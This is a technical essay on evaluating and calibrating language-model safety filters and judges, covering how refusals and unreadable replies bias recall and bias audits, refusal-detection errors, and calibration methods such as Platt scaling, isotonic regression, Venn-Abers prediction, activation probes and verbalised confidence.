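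A labelled test set shows the class of every message, so a higher refusal rate on harmful messages doesn't by itself distort recall. Let $c$ be the coverage on harmful messages, meaning the share of them that get a verdict. Let $R_{\text{parsed}}$ be the recall on those messages and $R_{\text{unparsed}}$ the recall the filter would have had on the others if it had answered. The recall on all harmful messages is then

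$$R = c\,R_{\text{parsed}} + (1-c)\,R_{\text{unparsed}}$$

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × $R_{\text{unparsed}}$, or 0.60 + 0.30 × $R_{\text{unparsed}}$. Dropping the unparsed replies amounts to assuming that $R_{\text{unparsed}}$ is also 0.857. The results can't confirm this because the verdicts needed to check it are missing.

The measured accuracy is slightly too high even if the assumption holds. The filter does worse on harmful messages, which make up 10% of the batch but only 7.4% of the parsed replies. Weighting the two classes by their shares of the batch lowers the accuracy from 0.971 to 0.967.

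Xun and colleagues checked the assumption for exam questions. Without images, GPT-5 was right on about 64% of the questions it attempted. The researchers then resent the questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had refused and told the models to guess if they had to. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, while random guessing would get about 20%. The models had mostly refused questions they could not answer, so dropping those questions overstated their accuracy.

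A model used as a safety filter is likely to refuse most often on harmful messages, which are the ones it most needs to judge. The moderation prompt contains the harmful text, which can trigger the model's trained refusals as well as the provider's filters. In the meme study, slurs and photographs of Hitler triggered refusals, but so did a popular joke picture of Leonardo DiCaprio and a caption about India after independence. A refusal is therefore some evidence that a message is harmful, but not enough to classify it as harmful.

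Dropping refusals can bias the filter's measured recall in either direction. The figure will be too low if the model refused blatant threats that it would have classified easily, and too high if it refused veiled threats that it would have misjudged.

Refusals can also skew results on questions of opinion. In Pires and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 declined to answer more often when the person in the scene had not helped. Their average opinion of unhelpful people therefore comes only from the scenes they judged, which may not be typical.

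### Graders that read refusals as passes

Keeping refusals in the data isn't enough if the next program misreads them. Kashif and colleagues gave Llama two sets of prompts, half describing an American and half a North Korean. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 and 33. The researchers scored all 154 refusals for bias with seven tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges.

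The two Gemma judges flagged most refusals, but they also flagged most other replies, so their ratings carried little information. The tools that did distinguish between replies flagged few refusals. The Llama judge flagged 14% of them in the first set and 9% in the second, the Mistral judge flagged 2% and 0%, and a word list called Bias-Lexicon flagged 2% and 3%. The toxicity classifier flagged none.

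Those passes narrowed the measured gap between the two nationalities. In the first set, among replies that answered the question, the Llama judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03. For the Mistral judge, it fell from 4.96 to 3.78. Llama had refused North Korean prompts more often, and this made its treatment of North Koreans look less biased.

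HurtLex, the second word list, seemed to be an exception because it flagged every refusal. This happened because the list contains the word "can" and the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t". With "can" removed from the list, HurtLex flagged 21% of the refusals in the first set and 25% in the second.

Each pass is defensible on its own, because a polite refusal contains nothing biased. The unequal treatment shows up only in a comparison of refusal rates between groups, which a tool that reads one reply at a time can't make. All of the refusals came from one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others, but the mechanism is more general. A yes-or-no grader asked whether a reply is harmful will probably answer no for any refusal, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

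### Mistakes in detecting refusals

Studies often find refusals by searching for typical phrases, but these searches miss some refusals and wrongly flag other replies. Kashif and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I can't" and also removed any text shorter than 50 characters. In the first set, this removed 67 replies, and a manual check found that four of them were not refusals. The length rule would not work for yes-or-no verdicts because it would remove every one-word answer.

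In the second set, the search initially missed 20 refusals, all in replies about North Koreans. Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the search pattern matched only a straight one. Before the fix, Llama seemed to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.76.

Some replies begin like refusals but then answer. In the first set, 36 of the 297 replies that passed the filter opened with a statement about being an AI before addressing the question. Treating every reply with that opening as a refusal would have discarded real answers. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for such replies. They were more common among replies about Americans, so putting them in either of the other categories would change the comparison.

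### Recovering a verdict

The easiest remedy is a more lenient parser, which can safely ignore capitalization, punctuation and apostrophe style. Accepting the first label anywhere in the reply is riskier. It would recover the "bad" in Llama 2 13B's long reply, but it would also count Claude's refusal to call someone "good" or "bad" as "good". In a yes-or-no task, searching for the letters "no" finds them inside "cannot" and "know", and even a whole-word search finds "no" in "There is no way to tell". The parser should accept only clear answers and pass everything else to the next step.

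When pattern matching fails to find an answer, the next step can be a second model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, searched multiple-choice and numerical replies for known answer patterns and used GPT-4o mini as a backup. Across all their tests, they got a readable result from 99.9% of replies. In a manual check of 1,280 items, the human reading matched the software's in 98.7% of cases. For most of the benchmarks, the check covered only items the software had marked as incorrect or unreadable, so it could not detect replies misread as the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, a misreading is quite likely to match the right one.

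A second model used to interpret answers needs "no answer" among its options. Otherwise it has to turn each refusal into a verdict, which is worse than leaving the refusal unparsed. Its own output can also be unreadable, as happened with one refusal in each set when Kashif and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model as a judge.

Developers can also add "cannot tell" to the original model's allowed answers, as Song and colleagues did with "I don't know". The code can then count the replies in which the model declines, without recognising the many ways of phrasing a refusal. But the model may give this answer for cases that it could have judged, which lowers coverage. It may also use it both for messages that are too vague to classify and for messages that it refuses to discuss. Two separate labels would distinguish these cases. A provider filter can still block the reply, whatever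 answers the prompt allows.

#### Why forced verdicts are hard to trust

Constrained decoding restricts the model to the allowed answers, so only truncation, provider filters and technical faults can still prevent a readable verdict. This hides refusals but doesn't make the model any more able or willing to judge the message.

The answer-token score doesn't reveal a blocked refusal, because it leaves out the total probability of the two labels. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to the opening of a refusal, 0.018 to "Yes" and 0.012 to "No". With the refusal blocked, the verdict is yes and the score is 0.018 / 0.030 = 0.60, the same as for a message where the model gave "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.40 without any blocking.

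Forcing verdicts can hide errors, as the batch of 1,000 messages shows. If the 50 forced verdicts are no better than coin tosses, 15 of the 30 harmful messages among them and 10 of the 20 harmless ones get a yes. The filter then misses 25 harmful messages, 15 of them through forced noes, although its recall of 0.75, accuracy of 0.947 and coverage of 100% look sound. Of the forced noes, 60% are wrong, compared with 1.1% of the noes that the model gave freely. A moderator who could have reviewed 50 unparsed messages now has 897 messages marked no and can't tell which 25 of those noes were forced.

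Treating refusals as coin tosses may be too pessimistic for a moderation filter, because a model can refuse a message that it would recognise as harmful. For the exam questions this was close to accurate, since the GPT-5 models did only slightly better than chance when told to guess. That experiment also shows the value of a format that lets a model leave the answer blank. The prompt asked for a list of answers, which the models could leave empty, whereas a required true-or-false field would have hidden all of those refusals.

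Retrying until the model gives a verdict has the same effect as the constraint, but takes longer. For a one-token answer sampled at a temperature of 1, the probability that the first readable answer is yes equals the answer-token score, as it does under the constraint. For the refused message in the example, the code would need 33 attempts on average, and the verdict would be yes 60% of the time. The number of attempts would at least indicate how unlikely the model was to answer yes or no. With greedy decoding, repeating the same request normally returns the same refusal. Retries are more useful for faults unrelated to the message, such as a lost connection, and for truncated replies if the developer also raises the length limit.

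It is better to let the model answer freely first, apply the constraint only to replies that the parser rejects, and mark the resulting verdicts as forced. If the software provides the probabilities from before it blocks any tokens, the developer can also save the combined probability of yes and no. In the example, it is 0.03 for the refused message and 1.0 for the other, so the developer can still see that the model refused.

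### What to report

Reports should give coverage separately for each class. In the example, coverage is 95% overall, but 98% for harmless messages and only 70% for harmful ones. Kashif and colleagues similarly recommend that audits give the refusal rate for each group of people alongside the bias found in the answers. Counting unreadable answers by cause is also useful, because raising the length limit can fix truncation but not refusals.

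The report should also state the counting rule and give the results under the least and most favourable assumptions. For recall, these come from setting $R_{\text{unparsed}}$ to 0 and then to 1 in the formula above:

$$c\,R_{\text{parsed}} \;\le\; R \;\le\; c\,R_{\text{parsed}} + (1-c)$$

This gives a range of 0.60 to 0.90 in the example. By the same reasoning, the filter flags between 2.0% and 4.2% of harmless messages. These bounds hold regardless of why the replies are missing, but they don't account for the uncertainty that comes from a small test set.

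The bounds are often too wide to rank two filters. The rival filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages, and that recall falls inside the range, so the test can't show which filter would be better if both answered everything. The range for recall is as wide as the share of harmful messages without a verdict. Getting a verdict on 25 more harmful messages would narrow it from 30 percentage points to 5, but getting one on all 20 harmless messages without one would not narrow it.

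## Trials of calibrating scores when token probabilities are available

A badly calibrated answer-token score may still rank items well. With some labelled examples, a developer can often correct the scores without retraining the model. The simplest corrections adjust the difference between the two answers' logits, $d = z_+ - z_-$, which the developer can recover from a score $S$ as $\ln(S/(1-S))$.

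### Stretching and shifting the score

Temperature scaling divides this difference by a constant $T$ and converts the result back into a score, $\sigma(d/T)$. The developer computes scores for items with known answers and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss. For example, a score of 0.999 corresponds to a difference of 6.9. With $T = 3$, the difference becomes 2.3 and the score drops to 0.909.

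Temperature scaling divides the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits by a positive number. This never changes which of two items scores higher, so AUROC stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state this for every strictly increasing correction. A difference of zero also stays at zero, so no score crosses 0.5. Temperature scaling can make a model less confident, but it can't correct a bias towards "no".

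Platt scaling can, because it adds a second constant:

$$S' = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

The slope $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, and $b$ shifts all the items' scores up or down. As long as $a$ is positive, the ranking again stays the same.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tried these methods on five open models that solved arithmetic word problems. In one test, each model judged whether its own answer was true, and the researchers computed a score from the probabilities of the "True" and "False" tokens. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 35% of the hardest set, and its scores had a calibration error of 0.333. Adjusting the scores with the fitted constants $a = 0.57$ and $b = -1.74$, which turn a score of 0.90 into 0.38, reduced the error to 0.087.

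A low calibration error after Platt scaling can also mean that little information is left in the score. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the error on an easier set, GSM8K, fell from 0.315 to 0.016. But the fitted slope was only 0.054, so raw scores of 0.001 and 0.999 become 0.52 and 0.70. The model was right 65% of the time, and nearly every corrected score is close to that. For Qwen3 4B on another set, the slope was negative, so the correction reversed the ranking. A developer should check the slope as well as the error. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) similarly reports that Platt scaling gave low calibration errors but high Brier scores for confidence that models wrote as text. The paper recommends temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking, although Platt scaling does too if the slope is positive.

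Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine moderation filters on twelve datasets, comparing the probability of the chosen label with how often that label was right. Several filters made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, and even the best filter had an average calibration error of 14.4% on users' prompts. They describe the filters as overconfident and found temperature scaling effective, particularly for classifying chatbots' replies.

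One of their results doesn't fit that description. On prompts written to get around safety training, the WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. So at least 21 of the 35 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested, and a temperature above 1 would make the calibration of those verdicts worse.

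### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of a yes never falls as the score rises. Suppose six messages, ordered from lowest to highest score, are labelled no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. The method starts with each message in its own group and merges two neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has a higher share of yeses. Here the second, third and fourth messages merge into one group with one yes in three. Each message's corrected score is its group's share of yeses, so the scores are 0, then 0.33 three times, then 1 twice.

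Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, so it can fix errors that adjusting one or two constants can't. On the hardest problems, Qwen3 4B gave the tokens of its answers almost 100% probability on average, but only 70% of the answers were right. Ma and colleagues reduced the calibration error from 0.298 to 0.131 with the best temperature, 4.48, and to 0.077 with isotonic regression.

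The example also shows the method's weaknesses. The top group gets a score of exactly 1 from only two messages, and a single harmless message given that score would make the log loss infinite. Merging also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combined the verdicts of several judge models, found that isotonic regression memorised its calibration data when the scores took few distinct values. It calls Platt scaling the most robust default.

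*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) applied both methods to three models after reinforcement learning, and neither method was consistently better. Isotonic regression left the smaller calibration error for all three models on OpenAI's moderation data, but for only one on XSTest, another safety dataset. The errors left after calibration ranged from 1.6 to 12.8 percentage points.

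Venn-Abers prediction accounts for the thin evidence by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new item. The developer adds the item to the labelled set as a no, fits the curve and reads off the item's value, $p_0$, then changes the label to yes and refits to get $p_1$. If a new message scores above all six in the example, labelling it no gives the top group two yeses out of three, so $p_0 = 0.67$. Labelling it yes gives $p_1 = 1$. A wide gap between the two values signals that the labelled set had few similar examples.

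Most programs need a single number. If the true label is yes, $p_1$ came from the correct fit, and using some other value $p$ adds $\ln(p_1/p)$ to the log loss. If it is no, the added loss is $\ln((1-p_0)/(1-p))$. Making the two equal gives

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

For the new message this is 0.75, whereas a single isotonic fit would give 1. With more labelled data, the two values are closer together. For example, 0.70 and 0.76 merge into 0.76 / 1.06 = 0.717. If the new item joins a group that has $k$ yeses among $n$ items, the formula reduces to $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is never exactly 0 or 1.

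If the labelled items and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the method guarantees that whichever of $p_0$ and $p_1$ belongs to the true label is calibrated. Calibration concerns groups of items and doesn't bound the chance for any single one. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), which includes the method in a comparison for classifiers in general, therefore overstates the guarantee when it describes the pair as an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability.

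#### The BoolQ experiment

Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Venn-Abers prediction in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, with 2,541 labelled questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. They tried the label tokens with and without a leading space. They also compared the usual two-label score with the plain probability of yes among all tokens. The best temperature depended heavily on these choices:

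| Label tokens | Two-label score | Probability of yes among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With a leading space | Lowest error at a temperature of about 33 | Lowest error at about 1.8, rising quickly on either side |
| Without a leading space | Lowest error at a fairly low temperature | High error at every temperature |

Venn-Abers prediction had a low calibration error in all four cases, except at temperatures below 1. The error was low because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, which temperature doesn't change when there are two labels. The exception probably occurs because very low temperatures push scores so close to 0 and 1 that rounding creates ties. Ranking quality was about the same before and after the correction.

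The result is weaker evidence against temperature scaling than it looks. A developer would fit the temperature for one choice of tokens and keep it, so sensitivity to a wrong temperature matters little. A low error at a temperature of 33 also means little, since that temperature turns a score of 0.999 into 0.55. Venn-Abers prediction also used far more labels than are needed to fit a single constant, and the researchers acknowledge that requiring so many may be impractical in some applications.

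Results were worse on the second task, film reviews, because the model's vocabulary had no "Neg" token without a leading space, so the negative label always scored zero.

### Correcting a lean towards one label

Some methods only remove a model's preference for one answer word. They measure the average logit difference $d_0$ on a set of reference inputs and subtract it from each item's logit difference. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, so for yes-or-no questions it doesn't change the ranking and can't correct general overconfidence.

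The methods differ in the inputs they use to estimate a model's bias towards yes or no. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no data because it replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. If the model then gives yes 0.3 and no 0.7, the method divides each item's probabilities by these numbers and rescales the results to sum to 1. An item with 0.40 for yes and 0.60 for no then scores 0.61 for yes, so its verdict changes from no to yes. Batch calibration, from 2024, averages over a batch of real but unlabelled items. *RBCorr* averages over about 100 labelled questions, half with the answer yes and half with no.

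Bhatt and Ivanova, who developed RBCorr, compared the three methods on four sets of yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured bias as the distance between the share of yes answers and the correct 50%. The table gives their results for the chat version, with changes in percentage points:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr | Bias before | Bias after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
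| Arithmetic | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| Reading comprehension | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Properties of things | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Everyday knowledge | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0.122 | 0.018 |

The base model gained much more from RBCorr, between 6.6 and 28.9 points. So correction can often remove a chat model's lean without making its answers much more accurate. On exam questions with four options, the base model lost between 9.5 and 14 points with contextual calibration. But for moderation filters, Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration the most useful method for classifying users' prompts, and they recommend it particularly when no labelled data are available.

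All of these test questions were balanced between yes and no, which real traffic rarely is. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages, 10% were harmful, the scores were perfectly calibrated and the average logit difference was −3.7. Batch calibration would treat this average as a lean towards "no" and subtract it, which raises scores of 0.01 to 0.29 and scores of 0.14 to 0.87. The filter would flag twice as many messages, and its scores would no longer be calibrated. RBCorr uses a balanced reference set, so it doesn't treat a rare class as a lean, but its scores suit an even mix of classes and still need adjusting for the real base rate.

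### How many labels, and what happens when the data shift

Temperature and Platt scaling have only one or two constants to fit, so they should need few labels. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were enough for large improvements, including with isotonic regression. They needed fewer examples on hard problems than on easy ones. A small random sample of easy problems contains mostly confident right answers, so it provides little evidence of how often the model is confidently wrong.

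A filter for rare harms has the same difficulty. If 10% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 50 will contain only about five harmful ones. The developer can label more of the rare class but then has to correct for the changed base rate with a formula such as Elkan's.

A correction fitted on one dataset often fails on another. In Ma and colleagues' tests, an isotonic curve fitted to Llama's answer-token probabilities on GSM8K lowered its calibration error on the hardest set by 0.209. But a curve fitted on the hardest set, where most of Llama's answers were wrong, raised the error on GSM8K by 0.189 because it lowered scores too far for a set where most answers were right.

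Moving a correction between models could be worse. The temperature fitted for Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's calibration error on the same problems from 0.166 to about 0.82. Llama had answered 82% of them correctly, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero. Confidence could fall that low because it was measured as a probability among all tokens, and a high temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no ratio can't have this effect, since the chosen label always keeps a score of at least 0.5.

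*RBCorr*'s corrections also often failed to transfer. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets met that standard, as did only 10% of those between models or between prompts. Even rewording a prompt therefore requires a new calibration set.

A few labels from the new task seem to be more useful than many from an old one. Afrin and Shihab studied 1,176 transfers between eight kinds of task, with thirteen judge models that wrote their confidence as a number. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labels from the new task. The individual test sets were small, with 24 items each in the main design, so only the totals are informative.

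They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on new data without either labels or further assumptions. Suppose, for example, that every new item gets the same score and the share of positives is either 25% or 75%. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any probability the developer assigns will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

### The mean of a rating instead of its most likely value

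The answer-token score is the expected value of a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. When a judge model rates something from 1 to 9, the software usually keeps only the most likely rating, but it could also compute an expected value by multiplying each rating by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a judge gives one essay 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and another the same ratings with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the means are 7.3 and 6.7.

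Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with four judge models on pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. Using the mean identified the better reply more often than using the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons between the two methods. When the judges rated each reply separately and gave no explanation first, switching to the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

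Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and a tie counted as half a point. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, 22 points above the 50% credited for ties, which accounts for about 17% × 22 = 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. The probabilities therefore contained information about pairs that the written ratings could not separate. The mean also reduced the squared error, from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o.

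Asking the judge for a brief explanation before the rating removed much of the benefit. The explanation narrowed the spread of the ratings, just as written reasoning narrows the spread of yes-or-no scores. For judges rating replies separately, leaving out the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the most likely rating. But when the smaller judges compared two replies directly, most did much worse without an explanation. Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 69.7% to 48.8% with the mean.

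Averaging can also make a judge more consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's ratings of replies with its direct choices between them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two conflicted in 23.3% of pairs under ordinary ratings and in 14.9% with averaged ratings on a finer scale. A developer who copies the method would do better to divide the probabilities of the rating tokens by their sum, because the paper's formula applies softmax to the probabilities themselves, which would turn 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.69 and 0.31.

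Filters that name the kind of harm need scores averaged over whole outputs. Llama Guard, Meta's family of moderation models, writes "unsafe" followed by codes such as S1 and S3. The probability of S3 at that point depends on the codes already written, and a category that the model didn't write has no probability there. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, followed many likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those that contained each code. For Llama Guard 3, this raised AUROC from 0.777 to 0.906 on artificial test messages and from 0.640 to 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public dataset. This method requires many more runs of the model for each message, which may be too slow for a live filter.

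### Reading the model's internal activations

Temperature and Platt scaling normally keep the order of the items, so they can't help a team that has time to review only the most doubtful 5%. That team needs a better ranking, and Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, looked for one inside the model using a probe. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

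Three open models attempted mathematics problems from two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then judged whether their own solutions were right. Gulati and Wunder computed the answer-token score from each judgment. They then reran each prompt and recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads just before the verdict. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of the text. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data and trained five small neural networks on those heads' outputs. The probe's score is the average of the five networks' scores.

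The table shows the share of all wrong solutions that fell within the 5% with the lowest scores, together with the AUROC of the bare verdict, the token score and the probe:

| Model and dataset | Wrong solutions | Caught by token score | Caught by probe | AUROC, verdict | AUROC, token score | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
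| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

Replacing the verdict with the token score gives the largest gain in most rows and requires no training or labels. Between 68% and 96% of the token scores lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and many were tied. For example, Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K had only 144 distinct values. But no more than two solutions were tied at the 5% cutoff in any setting, so the scores could still be used to choose which solutions to review. Using only the 20 most probable tokens, which is what a commercial service would return, changed AUROC by less than 0.0001.

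The probe caught more errors than the token score in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. For Gemma on GSM8K, a reviewer reading 66 of the 1,319 solutions would find 39 of the 80 wrong ones using the probe, compared with 21 using the token score.

The gains on MATH are small partly because, when 49.4% of solutions are wrong, reviewing 5% of solutions can catch at most 5 / 49.4 = 10.1% of the wrong ones. The probe reached that limit for Llama, so practically every solution it selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those the token score selected.

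AUROC can hide such gains. Let $R(m)$ be the share of errors caught when the team reviews a fraction $m$ of the solutions, and let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are wrong. Gulati and Wunder prove that

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For a fixed error rate, AUROC therefore depends on the average of $R$ over all possible budgets, and a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. If 8% of solutions are wrong, catching ten percentage points more errors at every budget up to 5%, and the same number at larger budgets, would raise AUROC by only about 0.005. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe caught 9.3 points more errors than the token score at a 5% budget, although its AUROC was slightly lower, by a margin that could be chance. At a 20% budget, the probe's advantage for Qwen and Gemma on GSM8K had largely disappeared.

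The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it learned from roughly 7,000 labelled solutions per setting and the token score used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would use a baseline trained on the token score and other visible features, such as solution length. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't usually give. Its output is not calibrated, because the training repeated examples of the rarer class, so a team that wants probabilities would have to recalibrate it on separate labels.

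The probe did not transfer well to the other dataset. In all six cases, its AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset, by 0.04 to 0.27. The untrained token score beat the transferred probe in five of them. For Llama, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.696 for the token score. The model's numerical precision and the maximum solution length also differed between the two datasets, so it is unclear which change lowered the AUROC. The token score is the safer choice when there are no labels from the new setting.

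## Trials of recovering scores when the model returns only words

Probes need a model's activations and answer-token scores need its logprobs, but some services return only text. For example, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, could not get token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. A developer can still ask the model to write a numerical score, or send several requests and calculate a score from the replies.

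### Asking for a number

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text, such as "positive, 85%". It takes one call and a few extra tokens. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for it on SST-2, a set of 872 sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative. The model used only eight numbers: 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. More than half of its answers were exactly 95%. On three datasets with more classes it used 11 or 12 numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were no more varied, and neither a scale from 0 to 9 nor written reasoning solved the problem.

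Beyazit and colleagues found the same on 11 two-class datasets with about 42,000 items in total. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 16 distinct probabilities, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 21 and Amazon's Nova Pro wrote 23. The Qwen model's answer-token scores took 41,671 distinct values. Most of the written numbers ended in 0 or 5, and the researchers suspect that models learned rounding from human text. With so few distinct probabilities, there are few cutoffs to choose from and wide gaps between them. When recall was divided into equal intervals, each interval had to be 45 percentage points wide to contain an available cutoff for Claude, compared with 2.8 points for Qwen's token scores.

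Asking for finer numbers can make the scores worse. The most detailed prompt told Qwen to pick out features of the item, give each a weight and calculate a score with a formula of its choice. This raised the number of distinct values from 28 to 179, but the extra digits came from weights the model had made up, and AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.663. Milder requests did less harm. Asking Claude for a rough value and then a small adjustment raised the number of distinct values on the combined data from 15 to 45 and AUROC from 0.77 to 0.80, but it lowered the average AUROC across the separate datasets from 0.80 to 0.79.

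Evidence conflicts on whether stated numbers are calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model estimated, for 490 pairs of replies, the chance that the first was better. The average calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average weights every bin of scores equally, however few pairs it contains. Even so, where the stated probabilities averaged 69%, the first reply won only 46% of the time.

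*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports much worse results. Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy must have been 40% or lower, so the models stated high confidence on tasks they mostly failed. After one rewording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of SST-2 items.

Stated confidence does have an advantage when the model reasons first. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-32B's token probability and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When they switched reasoning on, the AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.529 for token probability but stayed at 0.66 for stated confidence.

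### How sparse scores distort comparisons

Having few distinct confidence scores also distorts a common measure of their quality, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve describes a system that declines to classify the items it is least sure of, and it plots accuracy on the remaining items against the share rejected. A larger area is better. Each threshold gives one point, so the software has to interpolate between points. Linear interpolation joins them with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

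Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states the same confidence for every item. The confidence is useless, so the only real choice is to keep every answer, at 70% accuracy. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. Linear interpolation draws a line from 0.70 to 1, which gives an area of 0.85, while stepwise interpolation gives 0.70.

The choice reversed the ranking of methods for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets:

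| Confidence score | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled labels | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, after listing the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among four samples fell from first place to last, and its result was close to the 0.652 that random confidence scores achieved. Claude's results changed similarly. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier papers, so some rankings in the literature may have the same flaw.

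They call stepwise interpolation the correct method, which is slightly too strict, because a system can stop between two thresholds by rejecting some of the tied items at random. In their main example, rejecting the 205 least confident SST-2 sentences gives 97.9% accuracy, and the next threshold rejects 345 and gives 98.7%. They conclude that a user who needs 98% must reject 345. But these figures imply 14 errors among the 667 sentences kept at the first threshold, one more than 98% accuracy allows, and seven errors among the 140 tied sentences between the thresholds. Rejecting a random 22 of those 140 would bring the expected accuracy to 98%, with 26% of all sentences rejected.

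Their own remedy for sparse values uses the probabilities of the digits. If $d$ is a digit from 0 to 9, the score is

$$\sum_{d} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95%. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The score is then 88 + 3.5 = 91.5%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the second digit depend on the first.

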